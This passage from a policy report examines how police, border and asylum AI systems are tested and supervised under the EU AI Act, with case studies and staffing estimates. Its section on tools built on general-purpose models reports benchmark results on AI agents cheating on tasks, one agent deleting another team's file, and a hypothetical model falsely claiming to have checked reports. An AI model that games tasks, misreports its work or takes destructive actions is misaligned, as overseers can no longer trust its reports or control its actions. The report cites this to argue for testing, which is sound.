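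Gemma Galdon Clavell, who founded Eticas, told ABC News that the engineers never had data on what happened to women after VioGén scored them. That seems too strong, since Eticas's own audit mentions studies of how well the system predicts violence, which require some record of later events. The audit's better point is that most of these studies come from researchers who helped develop the system. Eticas sells audits, so it has an interest in recommending them, but that does not weaken the case for letting an outsider see the data.

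The ministry's defence of VioGén has a similar gap. In The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who helped create VioGén and works for the ministry, says there would be more homicides without it. He may be right, but showing this would require comparing women scored by VioGén with similar women whom the police protected without a score.

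Spain introduced a new version, VioGén 2, in 2025, so the audit's figures describe an older system. The Act now lists tools that assess a person's risk of becoming a crime victim as high-risk, but a ministry that develops one for its own police can still assess it without an outside body.

The Basque Country has its own police force, which uses its own tool. *Judging the algorithm* (Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García Marcos, 2022) explains that the authorities introduced it to make up for a shortage of human experts. A tool introduced for this reason needs more outside testing, because fewer people are available to notice its mistakes.

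### Predicting where crime will happen

The Dutch police's Crime Anticipation System divides the map into squares of 125 by 125 metres and highlights those where crimes such as burglary seem most likely. Researchers at the Dutch Police Academy evaluated a national pilot in 2017, with the cooperation of the police, and found no clear evidence that the system reduced burglary. This doesn't mean its predictions were inaccurate, because even accurate predictions won't prevent crime if officers ignore them or can do little when they arrive.

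In *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023), the news organisation The Markup tested how accurately Geolitica, formerly PredPol, predicted crime in Plainfield, New Jersey. The reporters found the software's predictions on an unsecured server and got the crime reports through a public records request. They counted a prediction as correct if a crime of the predicted type took place in the predicted area and police shift. They also enlarged the predicted areas from 500 to 600 feet a side, which favoured the software.

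Patrols can prevent the crimes that software predicts, so The Markup left out every predicted location that officers had visited. Of 38 police departments, only Plainfield supplied enough patrol data for this. Plainfield was an unusually clean test because its department had hardly used the software. Officers had visited 129 of 23,760 predicted locations, and officials said those visits were coincidental.

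| | Predictions | Success rate | Reported crimes predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery and aggravated assault | 5,722 | 0.6% | 20 of 139 |
| Burglary | about 10,100 | 0.1% | 8 of 116 |
| All predicted types | 23,631 | under 0.5% | 34 of 336 |

The Markup's conclusion that the software did slightly better than throwing darts at a map is too harsh for robbery and assault. Plainfield covers about six square miles, or roughly 470 of the enlarged squares. The software made about 19 predictions of these crimes a day, each for a shift of just under 12 hours, so at any moment its predictions covered about nine squares, or 2% of the city. Randomly chosen squares would have matched about three of the 139 crimes, while the software's predictions matched 20.

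But random squares are a very low standard. The Markup cites a study of Seattle in which half of all reported crime happened on 4.5% of the city's blocks, and experienced officers already know such places. A comparison with a simple map of last year's crimes would be useful, but The Markup did not make one. Others can start checking the work with The Markup's public collection of code and data, *investigation geolitica plainfield*.

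The test also has the problem of biased records. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) notes that Americans reported less than half of violent and property crimes to the police in 2022. Some predictions may therefore have matched crimes that nobody reported. Geolitica did not respond to the findings and planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking hired Geolitica's engineers but said it had not bought the prediction code.

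The AI Act might not require a vendor to assess software that only ranks places. The crime-risk entries in Annex III concern the risk that a person will offend or become a victim, so such a tool is probably not high-risk under them.

### Lie detection at the border

iBorderCtrl was an EU-funded research project that ran from 2016 to 2019. Part of it was an automated interview in which an animated border guard questioned travellers and software looked for signs of lying in their faces. The project's early test involved 32 volunteers, some of whom were told to lie, and the software was right about three-quarters of the time. If each volunteer counts as one trial, a result of 24 out of 32 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between about 57% and 89%.

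Even if the 75% figure were exact, the software would be useless for screening. Suppose 100 of 100,000 travellers lie about something important. The software would flag 75 of the liars and about 25,000 honest people, so only 0.3% of those flagged would be lying.

The volunteers were also a poor substitute for travellers. Someone who lies because a researcher asked them to has little to lose, while an honest traveller may be frightened, exhausted or unused to being questioned. When a reporter from The Intercept tried the system in 2019, it judged four of her 16 truthful answers to be false. One person's result proves little, but it is about the error rate implied by the project's own figure.

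No large independent test seems to have been published, and the later court case was about access to the project's documents, not its accuracy. Since then, the Act has made such tools high-risk without banning them at borders. A new version would need much better evidence, including tests on real travellers whose statements someone can verify independently.

### What providers and police check now

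The Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed 38 people in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden between summer 2024 and early 2025. Twenty-six worked for providers or deployers and 12 were outside experts. Ten interviews concerned asylum, six law enforcement, and the rest education, employment and public benefits. FRA also heard from 18 members of the public.

None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They concentrated on data protection, technical performance and business or legal risks, and some also looked for bias. Nobody interviewed about law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence, even though one of the tools labels complaints as probably false and another predicts how prisoners will behave.

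A deployer of the tool for prisoners said that two audits had found no bias related to the variables the tool uses, while an expert said that it appears to give systematically higher risk levels to Roma prisoners. Both could be right, because a tool that does not record ethnicity can still score an ethnic group higher through factors such as previous convictions or family circumstances. An audit limited to the tool's own variables would not find this.

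The people who could learn from outcomes also don't hear about them. One asylum office uses software to find security-related information in interviews and passes it to the security authorities. The office never hears whether the information was useful, so it cannot calculate even the share of alerts that were correct.

Some interviewees doubted that the Act covers their systems. An expert who had helped develop a law-enforcement tool thought the Act did not cover the tool because it lacks autonomy. People discussing the same system sometimes disagreed about whether it was high-risk. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of AI exclude some simple, established statistical methods, but FRA argues for a broad definition because simple systems can discriminate too. If a provider decides that a score calculated from a questionnaire and a set of weights is not AI, it will not assess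 the score under the Act.

The study is small, and only three of its interviewees were providers or deployers in law enforcement. The interviews also took place before the high-risk duties applied and before much of the guidance existed. The study therefore cannot show how common these practices are across Europe, but it gives buyers good reason to ask for the test results when a vendor says an audit found no bias.

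### Tools built on general-purpose models

A vendor can also build a tool on a general-purpose model, for example to summarise asylum interviews or find contradictions in witness statements. The vendor writes instructions for the model, connects it to documents and chooses its settings. A test result holds only for the model version, instructions, document connections and settings used in the test.

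The choice of model can make a large difference. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rate ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using.

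A vendor who changes the model needs to repeat the tests, because even models with similar names can behave differently. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs, while Gemini 4 Neon, which came out six days later, cheated in 8.0%. The tasks in those runs had nothing to do with policing or asylum, so the figures do not predict how often a model would cheat when reading a case file.

In an asylum tool, cheating might mean that the model says it has checked five reports on a country when it has opened only one. The tester should therefore examine the log of what the model did as well as the finished summary. Other useful checks are:

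- Run the same file 20 times. If the tool finds a contradiction in 12 runs and none in the other eight, its answer depends partly on chance.
- Plant known contradictions in some files and leave others consistent, then count how many the tool finds and how many it invents.
- Change only the applicant's name or nationality where it should make no difference, and see whether the assessment changes.
- Repeat the tests in each language the office uses, including on translated interviews.

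The contract should forbid the vendor from changing the model, instructions or settings without notice. If the model runs on another company's servers, the vendor also needs a way to lock the version, because otherwise an update could suddenly change the tool.

### What an outside test can settle

Testers can find some faults without knowing who offended or who lied. They can have two officers fill in the same questionnaire separately and compare the scores, or change a detail that should not matter and see whether the result changes. They can also compare a re-offending score with a rule based only on age and number of previous convictions to see whether the more complicated tool adds anything. If it does not, a police force has little reason to buy a product that is harder to explain in court.

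With good records, a tester can also measure how well a score predicts recorded events, and the report should describe the result in those terms. A tester can check the claim that a score "predicts a new conviction within two years", but can check "predicts dangerousness" only if the provider explains which events count as danger and how to observe them.

A tester should conclude that a tool measures nothing valid if it does no better than chance or a trivial rule on new people, or if its results change substantially when nothing relevant has changed. If nobody has independent evidence of the right answers, the tester should conclude that the provider has not shown the tool to be valid. The practical result is the same, because Article 15 requires the provider to demonstrate an appropriate level of accuracy.

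If a lie detector's score has no reliable connection with lying, having an officer review it does not fix the problem. The officer has nothing to interpret and may trust an honest traveller less because of the score. A lower threshold or more balanced training data will not help either. The tester should recommend that the authority not use such a tool, even if its documentation is complete and its error rates are the same for every group.

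## Supervising a system in use when its details are secret

A test before the sale shows how the face-search system performs on the tester's photographs. Once officers use the system, most of the evidence of its mistakes is in police files. The company and the supervisor can each see part of that evidence, and the public sees almost none.

### Monitoring by the company and the police

Article 72 requires the company to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its use, including how it interacts with other AI systems. The monitoring plan is part of the technical file, so the company must write it before selling the system. The Omnibus dropped a compulsory template for the plan and instead requires the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The European Parliament and Council expect this change to give companies more flexibility.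 The deadline leaves companies only three months to use the guidance before the high-risk duties begin.

The force must monitor the system too and pass relevant information to the company. But neither duty covers the "sensitive operational data" of law enforcement authorities, which Article 3(38) defines as data about preventing, detecting, investigating or prosecuting crime whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. Jones and Lanneau object that the Act does not settle who decides which data qualify. A force could try to apply the label to everything in its logs, but the data must meet the definition, and disclosing monthly totals will rarely endanger a prosecution.

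The company can detect problems from totals alone, without learning any names. In the running example, a year of searches should produce about 50 false matches, of which officers should reject about 45. If the force reports that officers rejected every candidate in 150 searches, either the software is returning more false matches than the test predicted or officers are rejecting correct matches. The purchase contract should list the totals that the force will send and how often it will send them.

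An asylum office has fewer grounds than the police to withhold data from a vendor. Article 72 exempts only the sensitive operational data of law enforcement authorities, and the Act defines such data as relating to criminal offences. The vendor of an asylum tool can therefore normally ask for performance data, within the limits of data protection law.

Article 26(10) adds duties for face searches on recorded images. To search for a particular suspect or convicted person, a police force needs permission from a judge or an authority whose decisions are binding, either beforehand or within 48 hours. It does not need permission for a first identification based on objective facts linked to the offence, which probably covers many searches with shop-camera stills. In every case, the force must record the search in the police file and show the record to the supervisor on request. It must also send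 the supervisor a yearly report on its use of the system. It can leave sensitive operational data out of both disclosures.

The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for criminal cases, because a suspect may not learn about a search until the trial, by which time the log could be gone. The police force should keep the log of any search that leads to an arrest until the case is over.

### Incidents and complaints

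Article 73 requires the company to report a "serious incident" to the supervisor. The term covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. If police arrest an innocent man after a false match, the arrest is not necessarily a serious incident, because it can be lawful if officers had other good reasons to suspect him. An arrest based solely on the match would be a serious incident, because Article 26(10) forbids it.

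The company must report an incident as soon as it finds a link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally within 15 days of the company or, where applicable, the force learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or disrupted infrastructure. The first report can be incomplete, so a company that is unsure whether an arrest counts can report it and add the details later.

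The vendor must then investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause. Before sending out an update, it should save a copy of the version that made the mistake, with its settings. The supervisor has seven days to take appropriate measures. If the AI Office supervises the vendor, the report goes there instead.

All this depends on somebody noticing that the software contributed to the arrest. If officers release the man after a day, the file may show only an ordinary case of mistaken identity. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* therefore calls complaints essential for enforcement. Any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach may complain. The supervisor must take complaints into account, but Article 85 does not entitle the complainant to a decision.

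If the police refuse to tell a person what data they hold about them, data protection law also lets that person ask the data protection authority to check on their behalf. The authority may tell the person only that it has made the check, but it can act on what it finds.

### Inspections and corrective orders

Article 74(12) gives the supervisor full access to the company's documentation and to its training, validation and test data, remotely if appropriate. The supervisor can get the source code only if it gives reasons, needs the code to judge compliance, and has either exhausted the tests and checks it can make with the company's data and documents or found them insufficient.

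Article 74(13) does not mention the trained model's parameters, without which source code would reveal little about a face-search system. Supervisors can probably obtain them under the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, which lets them demand technical data and access to embedded software, and carry out unannounced inspections. The AI Act extends these powers to cover deployers, so inspectors can visit the police station as well as the company.

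At the station, an inspector should first compare the software version and match cut-off with those in the certificate. A force that has lowered the cut-off to get more leads may be using a certified product at an untested setting. The inspector can then check a sample of searches to see what officers did with the candidate matches.

Article 79 requires the supervisor to evaluate whether the system complies with the Act if there is sufficient reason to believe that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system does not comply, the supervisor must order the company or the force to correct, withdraw or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall takes the system out of use where it is already installed. The supervisor sets the deadline, which may not exceed 15 working days.

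That is very little time to retrain and retest face-recognition software. The supervisor could realistically start by ordering a higher cut-off, or an end to searches with night-time images, until a corrected version is ready. If the company does not do enough, the supervisor must restrict or ban the product in its own country. Other countries' supervisors and the Commission then have three months to object. Article 82 also allows the supervisor to act against a system that has a valid certificate and meets every requirement but still presents a risk.

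### Documents and tests for equality bodies

Article 77 lets public bodies that enforce EU law on fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, request documentation kept under the Act. Under the 2024 text, they could demand any of this documentation and had to inform the market surveillance authority of the request. Under the amended version, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, they send their requests to that authority. It must grant access without undue delay and obtain the material from the company or the police if it does not have it. The requesting body has to show that it needs the material for its work.

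The new route under Article 77 helps an equality body with a small staff, because the supervisor has stronger powers to make a police force answer, but it also lets the supervisor delay. For a face-search system, the equality body may be asking the authority that issued the certificate for evidence that the certificate was a mistake. According to recital 36, equality bodies keep any power they have under other laws to question companies and police directly. An equality body should therefore check its national powers before relying on Article 77 alone.

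If the documents do not show whether someone has broken the law, the body can make a reasoned request for a technical test. The supervisor must organise the test within a reasonable time and closely involve the body. Suppose several Black women complain that officers questioned them after face searches, and the only test in the file included too few Black women to settle the matter. The equality body could then ask for one that included several thousand.

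This is one of the few ways to bring about an outside test of a re-offending score or a visa-risk tool, since those tools go through internal control. But confidentiality rules bind the equality body too, so it may be unable to show complainants the evidence.

### Trials on real people

A vendor may want to try a system on the public before selling it. Article 60 allows such trials for high-risk systems on these main conditions:

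- The vendor submits a plan, and the market surveillance authority approves it. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out such tacit approval.
- The trial lasts no longer than necessary and at most six months. The vendor can extend it by up to six more after notifying the authority and explaining why.
- Qualified people oversee the trial, and they can reverse or disregard the system's results.
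- The participants give informed consent. They may withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and may demand that the vendor delete their data.
- The vendor registers the trial. For police, migration, asylum and border systems, the entry goes into the non-public section of the EU database.

In law enforcement, a vendor may test a system on people without their consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. With a live camera in a railway station, for example, nobody can ask every passer-by. The test and its results must then have no negative effect on the people involved, and the vendor must delete their data afterwards.

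The ban on negative effects would cover arresting a wanted man because the camera recognised him during a trial. The police force can avoid this problem by putting only volunteers on the watchlist, as in the British tests of live face recognition. A live trial in which police look for real suspects also has to meet the conditions in Article 5.

Article 60 makes no such exception for asylum offices, so they always need consent. Asylum seekers may worry that refusing to take part in a trial will harm their application, even if they are told in writing that it won't. Someone with no role in the decision on the application should ask for consent, and the official who decides should not learn who refused.

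The authority can inspect a trial without warning, and can change, suspend or end it. Tacit approval is harder to defend when the public does not know about the trial and has not consented, so an authority that lacks the time to read a plan should refuse it rather than let it be approved by default.

### What stays secret

Article 49(4) closes part of the EU database to the public and also shortens the entries for police, migration and border systems. These entries omit the data the system uses, how it works, its instructions for use and the summary of the impact assessment. The supervisor can find out which forces have registered a product, but has to get the rest from the company or the force.

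Article 78 protects trade secrets, criminal proceedings, inspections, and public and national security. It has a stricter rule for systems that law enforcement, immigration or asylum authorities develop themselves. The technical file stays on the authority's premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance may see or copy it. The authority must give them access immediately when they ask. This rule does not cover the face-search system, because a company is the provider and keeps the file.

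Supervisors in different countries may exchange confidential information about police systems, but not sensitive operational data. An authority that receives such information must consult the authority that supplied it and the police force before disclosing anything that would endanger public and national security, though neither has a clear veto.

These confidentiality rules do not obviously prevent a supervisor from publishing error rates. The company must already give its customers the accuracy figures, and a false positive rate for each group reveals nothing about an investigation. If a supervisor refuses to publish a figure because of Article 78, it should name the interest that publication would harm.

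### The arguments for and against secrecy

Police argue for secrecy because criminals could adapt to what they learn about a system. A burglar who knows that the software fails on faces filmed from above can look for shops with high cameras. Details of the model could help someone design glasses that defeat it, and a description of a current search might warn a suspect. If neighbouring authorities use the same product, one that discloses its system's weaknesses may also expose theirs.

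Jones and Lanneau accept that police may need to keep details of particular investigations secret, but argue that the methods available to the police should be public so that voters can debate them. They also cite reports that American police conceal their use of face recognition, which prevents defendants from challenging the evidence. The police group whose lobbying they describe claimed credit for a change in the Council's position on publishing police AI systems. The people whom publication would expose therefore helped to write the exception, though the police argument may still be right.

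A supervisor can publish false positive rates in full and give misses only as an overall figure. Knowing how often the software picks out innocent people does not help criminals, and innocent people have the strongest claim to that information. Details of the conditions in which the software misses people, however, could help someone avoid recognition. Giving only an overall figure for misses may still be too cautious, since Britain's National Physical Laboratory published both error rates for the national police database at a range of thresholds.

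The current rules do not distinguish between details that an offender could exploit and details that an offender could not. The same section of the database conceals both a camera's weaknesses and a police force's purchase of a re-offending score, though it is hard to see how an offender could exploit knowledge of the purchase.

### The iBorderCtrl case

The best-known lawsuit over this kind of secrecy concerned iBorderCtrl, the EU-funded lie detector for travellers. De Bandt's *Breyer Case* explains that Patrick Breyer, a German digital rights activist and member of the European Parliament, asked the European Research Executive Agency for the project's documents. The agency, which managed the project for the EU, withheld much of the material, including parts of the ethics adviser's first report, because it said disclosure would harm the commercial interests of the companies and universities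 involved.

Breyer sued in March 2019, and in December 2021 the EU's General Court ordered a partial release. It held that the agency could not cite commercial interests to withhold passages on law and ethics that did not concern the group's own technology, but could withhold information about the tools themselves. The judges recognised a public interest in debating whether such technology is desirable and deserves public money, but thought the project's duty to publish its results would serve that interest. Breyer appealed, and the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal on 7 September 2023 (case C-135/22 P).

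The judges held that neither public funding nor a controversial purpose automatically overrides commercial secrecy. They did not decide whether border guards could lawfully use the lie detector. They applied the rules on access to documents held by EU bodies, so the judgment does not govern a request to a national police force. But a request for the test results of a system used by Europol would face those rules' exception for commercial interests.

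Breyer sought documents after the agency and the project's partners had agreed their terms. A police force has more leverage before it signs a purchase contract, because it can make publication of error rates a condition of the deal. The vendor then cannot easily call those figures a trade secret.

### Making a secret test credible

A supervisor can use several methods to persuade outsiders that a test they cannot see was sound:

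| Method | What outsiders learn | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Published summary | Error rates and test conditions | That the summary is fair |
| Test on sealed data inside police premises | Totals that another tester can check later | That the sealed cases are typical |
| Outside panel with security clearance | Whether independent experts accept the full report | The panel's competence and independence |
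| Report to parliament | How active the supervisor is | The details of individual tests |

A useful summary fits on a page. It should include the false positive rate for each group and the details in any sound test report, such as the software version, the cut-off and the number of searches. It should also list anything the supervisor left out, with the reasons.

For a sealed test, the tester selects cases on police premises and computes a digital fingerprint of the photographs and the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters a file. The tester gives the code to the supervisor and leaves with only the totals. If a court later doubts the result, another expert can confirm that the files are the same and run the test again. One weakness is that the tester needs to know who is in each still, so most cases will be ones the police have solved, and those may have better pictures than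 unsolved ones.

A panel is most useful when the summary has to leave out something important. Its members read the full report and publish an opinion on whether the summary is fair. The supervisor or parliament should appoint them, because a panel chosen by the police would not be independent of the police. Members also need the right to publish a dissent. A small country may have hardly anyone who understands face recognition, has a security clearance and has never worked for the police or the vendor.

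Reports to parliament can show how many complaints the supervisor received, how many systems it inspected and how often a force refused access, but few members of parliament could spot a badly chosen cut-off. Germany's Bundestag has decided that its digital committee will discuss the national AI law every six months with people from public administration, business, civil society and research, who may notice problems that members miss.

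Sealed tests and published summaries should come first because they produce figures that someone can check. A panel or a report to parliament adds little if nobody has measured the error rates.

### Who supervises police AI

A country that does not give the supervisory role in Article 74(8) of the AI Act to its data protection authority must choose another authority that meets the conditions in Articles 41 to 44 of the EU directive on police data. That authority must be free from outside instructions and have its own staff, with suitably qualified members appointed through a transparent procedure.

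Germany took this second route. Its national AI law, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), was published in the federal law gazette on 28 July 2026. It makes the Federal Network Agency, which regulates markets such as telecommunications and energy, the main AI supervisor. An independent chamber inside the agency supervises high-risk systems for police, borders, asylum and justice. Its three members are the agency's president and vice-presidents. They take no instructions, and agency staff who work for the chamber answer only to them.

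The Weizenbaum-Institut, a German research institute, reports that the draft law gave two reasons for passing over the federal data protection commissioner (BfDI). The government wanted to avoid splitting responsibilities, and it thought data protection authorities lacked experience with product regulation. In her *Stellungnahme der Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2026), the commissioner calls the second reason a problematic generalisation and adds that the AI Act itself uses the independence of data protection authorities as the benchmark for these sensitive areas. Experience with product regulation helps an inspector read the technical file, but knowledge of police databases is more useful for reading the logs.

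Hamburg, one of the 16 German states, argued that the draft breached Article 74(8). It treated a data protection authority, or one designated under the police directive, as the only options. This reading is too narrow because the article also permits "any other authority" that meets the conditions. It is reasonable to question whether the chamber meets them. The chamber is formally free from instructions, but its members also run an agency in the economics ministry's portfolio, and it uses that agency's staff. Hessen, another state, also doubted that the draft fully guaranteed the chamber's independence. The Datenschutzkonferenz, the joint body of Germany's data protection authorities, points out that EU legislators could agree on exceptions to the ban on live face recognition only if suitable supervision was in place.

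In 2025, the state data protection authorities objected that federal supervision of AI in the states' own core tasks was unconstitutional (Berliner Datenschutzbeauftragte, 2025). The enacted law met this objection by leaving AI that state bodies provide or use to authorities chosen under state law. Since most German police officers work for the states, the chamber will mainly deal with federal bodies such as the Federal Police and the asylum office.

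Several provisions in the Bundesgesetzblatt text limit what German supervisors can do:

- The chamber may not review whether a particular face search, or the order for it, was lawful under Article 5 or Article 26(10). It can find that the software makes too many mistakes, but not that officers should never have searched for a particular person.
- Supervisors may not collect data from public bodies if the protection of sources or classified material stands in the way. They may make an exception in an individual case if they need the data for their work and take the required precautions.
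- Before acting against a public body, a supervisor must let the authority that oversees that body comment. It can skip this step in an emergency, but on a literal reading not when the body is a law enforcement authority. A police force that misuses a dangerous system would then get more time than a school.
- Supervisors cannot fine public bodies. The European Data Protection Supervisor, by contrast, can fine EU bodies under certain conditions.
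- If the supervisor does not answer within 30 days, a trial on real people counts as approved.

The law also creates a central complaints office, which forwards each complaint to the right authority and tells the complainant where it went. The office matters because the federal chamber supervises one police force and a state authority another. The chamber must report to the Bundestag every year, starting with a report on 2026, due by 31 March 2027. The duties for high-risk AI begin in December 2027, so the first report covering a full year of them will come in 2029.

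| Model | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection authority, such as the European Data Protection Supervisor for Europol | Established independence and separate powers over police data | Has to learn product testing |
| Chamber inside a market regulator, as at German federal level | Can share methods with the main AI supervisor | Disputed independence and borrowed staff |
| An authority in each state, as for German state police | Fits the division of police powers | Supervisors may judge the same product differently |

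The supervisor of police AI is harder to identify in other countries. The European Commission publishes a list of national contact points, but in April 2026 it had no entry for most countries, and a contact point is not necessarily the police supervisor. Ireland's is a government minister, who could hardly meet the conditions on independence, so Irish police systems need a different supervisor. Luxembourg has provisionally chosen its data protection commission, and Italy has named its national cybersecurity agency, which answers to the prime minister. A vendor or complainant should ask the contact point which authority the country has designated under Article 74(8).

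## Whether there are enough testers

Europe probably needs only a few dozen specialists to certify police biometrics. But the Act spreads the work over 27 countries, many of which were late in choosing the authorities that would employ those specialists.

### Authorities and notified bodies

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. A week before the deadline, most were behind schedule, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of their progress. Most of the existing drafts had one central authority designate notified bodies and split market surveillance among many authorities.

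In March 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a note from the European Parliament's research service, recorded eight national contact points out of 27. The European Commission's list still had eight in April, three of which awaited formal adoption.

The number has grown since then. The German agency began its work on 29 July, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*. But the Danish newspaper B.T. reported on 6 August that Denmark still had no national supervisor (*EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler*, 2026). For other countries, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, keeps an overview of designations, last updated in June.

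*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, gives a much larger number and says that every member state met its duty to notify its authorities. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's list. The 2,000 appear to be mostly existing product inspectorates, since CMS's examples include a Greek recycling agency and a workplace safety office in northern Finland. Few of them will ever deal with a face-search system. CMS also counts 208 bodies that protect fundamental rights. These matter more for testing capacity because they can ask a supervisor to organise a technical test, and so compete for the same laboratories.

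Article 35, reproduced in the web guide *EU AI Act*, requires the Commission to publish a list of notified bodies and the activities each may perform, and to keep it up to date. Entries are best counted by code, because a body with codes only for medical devices adds no capacity for biometrics. For police systems, capacity depends on how many of the public authorities that act as notified bodies have staff who can assess them.

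The commercial side also showed signs of delay. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some countries were late in appointing the authorities that designate notified bodies. In July 2026, the German assessors' association was still calling on Germany to build up designation procedures quickly, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-MIG* (2026).

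### Staff and budgets

Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, described his new AI unit to members of Parliament in March 2026 without giving its headcount or budget, though he credited Parliament's help in the budget negotiations for the new recruits. He also said that a pilot project would show whether his office could run a proper regulatory sandbox with its current staff and technical capabilities. If the office is unsure it can run a sandbox, it may also struggle to certify a face-search system for Europol.

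The Commission's staffing figures give a sense of scale, although they concern other work. The unit that evaluates general-purpose models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission's Omnibus proposal estimated that the AI Office would need 53 full-time posts for its new supervisory tasks and an EU-level sandbox, and that it could fill 15 of those posts by moving existing staff. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) notes criticism of the Commission over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

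Article 70(6) requires each member state to report to the Commission every two years on how much money and staff its authorities, including data protection authorities, have and whether that is adequate. The first reports were due in August 2025, when most countries had yet to choose their authorities. The next are due in August 2027, only four months before the high-risk duties begin. An authority's total staff count is a poor guide because most of its staff handle data protection complaints. Parliaments should ask how many people can assess a biometric system and how much of their time the authority has reserved for it.

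### Five different shortages

More money would help with all of these shortages, but it would not solve some of them quickly:

- Assessors. Someone has to combine knowledge of machine learning, statistics, auditing and police work. Other industries want the same people. At a 2025 conference covered in RAPS's *Euro Convergence*, from an association of regulatory specialists, medical technology firms described difficulty in hiring software and AI experts.
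- Laboratories. A laboratory needs secure computers, a large database and staff who have tested biometrics before. Two of the best-known programmes, those of NIST and Britain's National Physical Laboratory, are outside the EU.
- Test data. The faces must be lawful to use, resemble the people the police search for, and be unknown to vendors. QbD Group's *New revision of Team-NB Position Paper on European AI Act* describes similar worries among medical notified bodies, which foresee problems in getting lawful access to manufacturers' data and to good independent data sets.
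- Security-cleared staff. An expert who may not see real police images can test a product only in artificial conditions. Clearances are national, so a specialist from another country may need a new check before starting work.
- Money. A public authority has to pay for staff before the first application arrives. Article 43(1) does not settle whether it may then charge the vendor, so national law should.

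The Omnibus did little to ease the data shortage. Its new Article 4a on sensitive data covers providers and deployers but does not mention notified bodies or laboratories. A tester can avoid much of this problem by recruiting volunteers who agree to the use of their photographs, but that takes time and costs money.

### What an assessment might cost

When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth around €170,000. Verification would add €3,000 to €7,500. These are averages for all kinds of high-risk AI, including products much simpler than a face-search system.

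A figure of up to €400,000 also appeared in the debate. It seems to come from a study for the Commission's impact assessment, which estimated that a quality management system costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. The top of that range plus one year's maintenance is about €400,000. The figure is therefore an upper estimate for a company without such a system, and most of the cost does not recur with each product.

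The Commission's verification estimate looks far too low for police biometrics. If an assessor costs €100,000 a year, including overheads, and works 200 days, each day costs €500. The estimate would then pay for between six and 15 days, which might be enough to read the technical file but not to test the system seriously. An assessment of 120 days would cost €60,000 in staff time, before any payment for volunteers or a laboratory.

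The Omnibus proposal also estimated that the whole package would save €297.2 to €433.2 million. This total does not give the cost of one assessment.

### How many people police biometrics would need

Suppose vendors want to certify 60 biometric systems for police, immigration and asylum authorities over three years. Each assessment takes 120 person-days, for example 30 for the audit of procedures, 30 for the technical file, 50 for tests and 10 for the decision. Each system then needs 20 days of follow-up a year.

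- Assessments: 60 × 120 ÷ 3 = 2,400 person-days a year
- Follow-up: 60 × 20 = 1,200 person-days a year
- Total: 3,600 person-days a year, or 18 people working 200 days each

This slightly overstates the early years, because it counts follow-up for all 60 systems from the start. If vendors apply at a steady rate, the work needs about 13 people in the first year, 15 in the second and 17 in the third. The result depends much more on the other assumptions:

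| Assumption changed | Person-days a year | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,600 | 18 |
| 30 systems | 1,800 | 9 |
| 60 days per assessment | 2,400 | 12 |
| 240 days per assessment | 6,000 | 30 |
| 150 productive days per person | 3,600 | 24 |
| 45 of the 60 systems arrive in the last year | 5,700 in that year | 29 |
| 120 systems, 240 days each, 150 productive days per person | 12,000 | 80 |

The row with 45 late arrivals includes follow-up only for the 15 systems already certified. This case may be the most realistic, because older products for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply and vendors have little reason to pay earlier. In that case, an authority that plans for an average year would face a queue in early 2030.

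Even 80 people is not many for the whole EU, but the work is hard to divide among 27 countries. Eighteen people would be two-thirds of a person per country, and one person can hardly be an expert in biometrics, statistics, cybersecurity, auditing and police law. If every country hired a team of five, the EU would need 135 people, and certification would take up less than a seventh of their time. They could spend the rest supervising systems already in use, including scoring tools that no outsider assessed before they were sold. A small country may still find it hard to justify the expense, or to keep good staff who certify one product every year or two.

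Demand could also fall suddenly once harmonised standards let vendors assess their own biometric systems. If an authority hires specialists in 2027, few vendors may need a certificate two years later. Some authorities will be tempted to wait for the standards rather than recruit, which would leave them with nobody to do the work in the meantime.

### The medical device backlog

The EU has run short of assessors before while replacing a product law. The 2017 regulation on medical devices required notified bodies to apply for new designations and manufacturers to get new certificates, even for many products already on sale.

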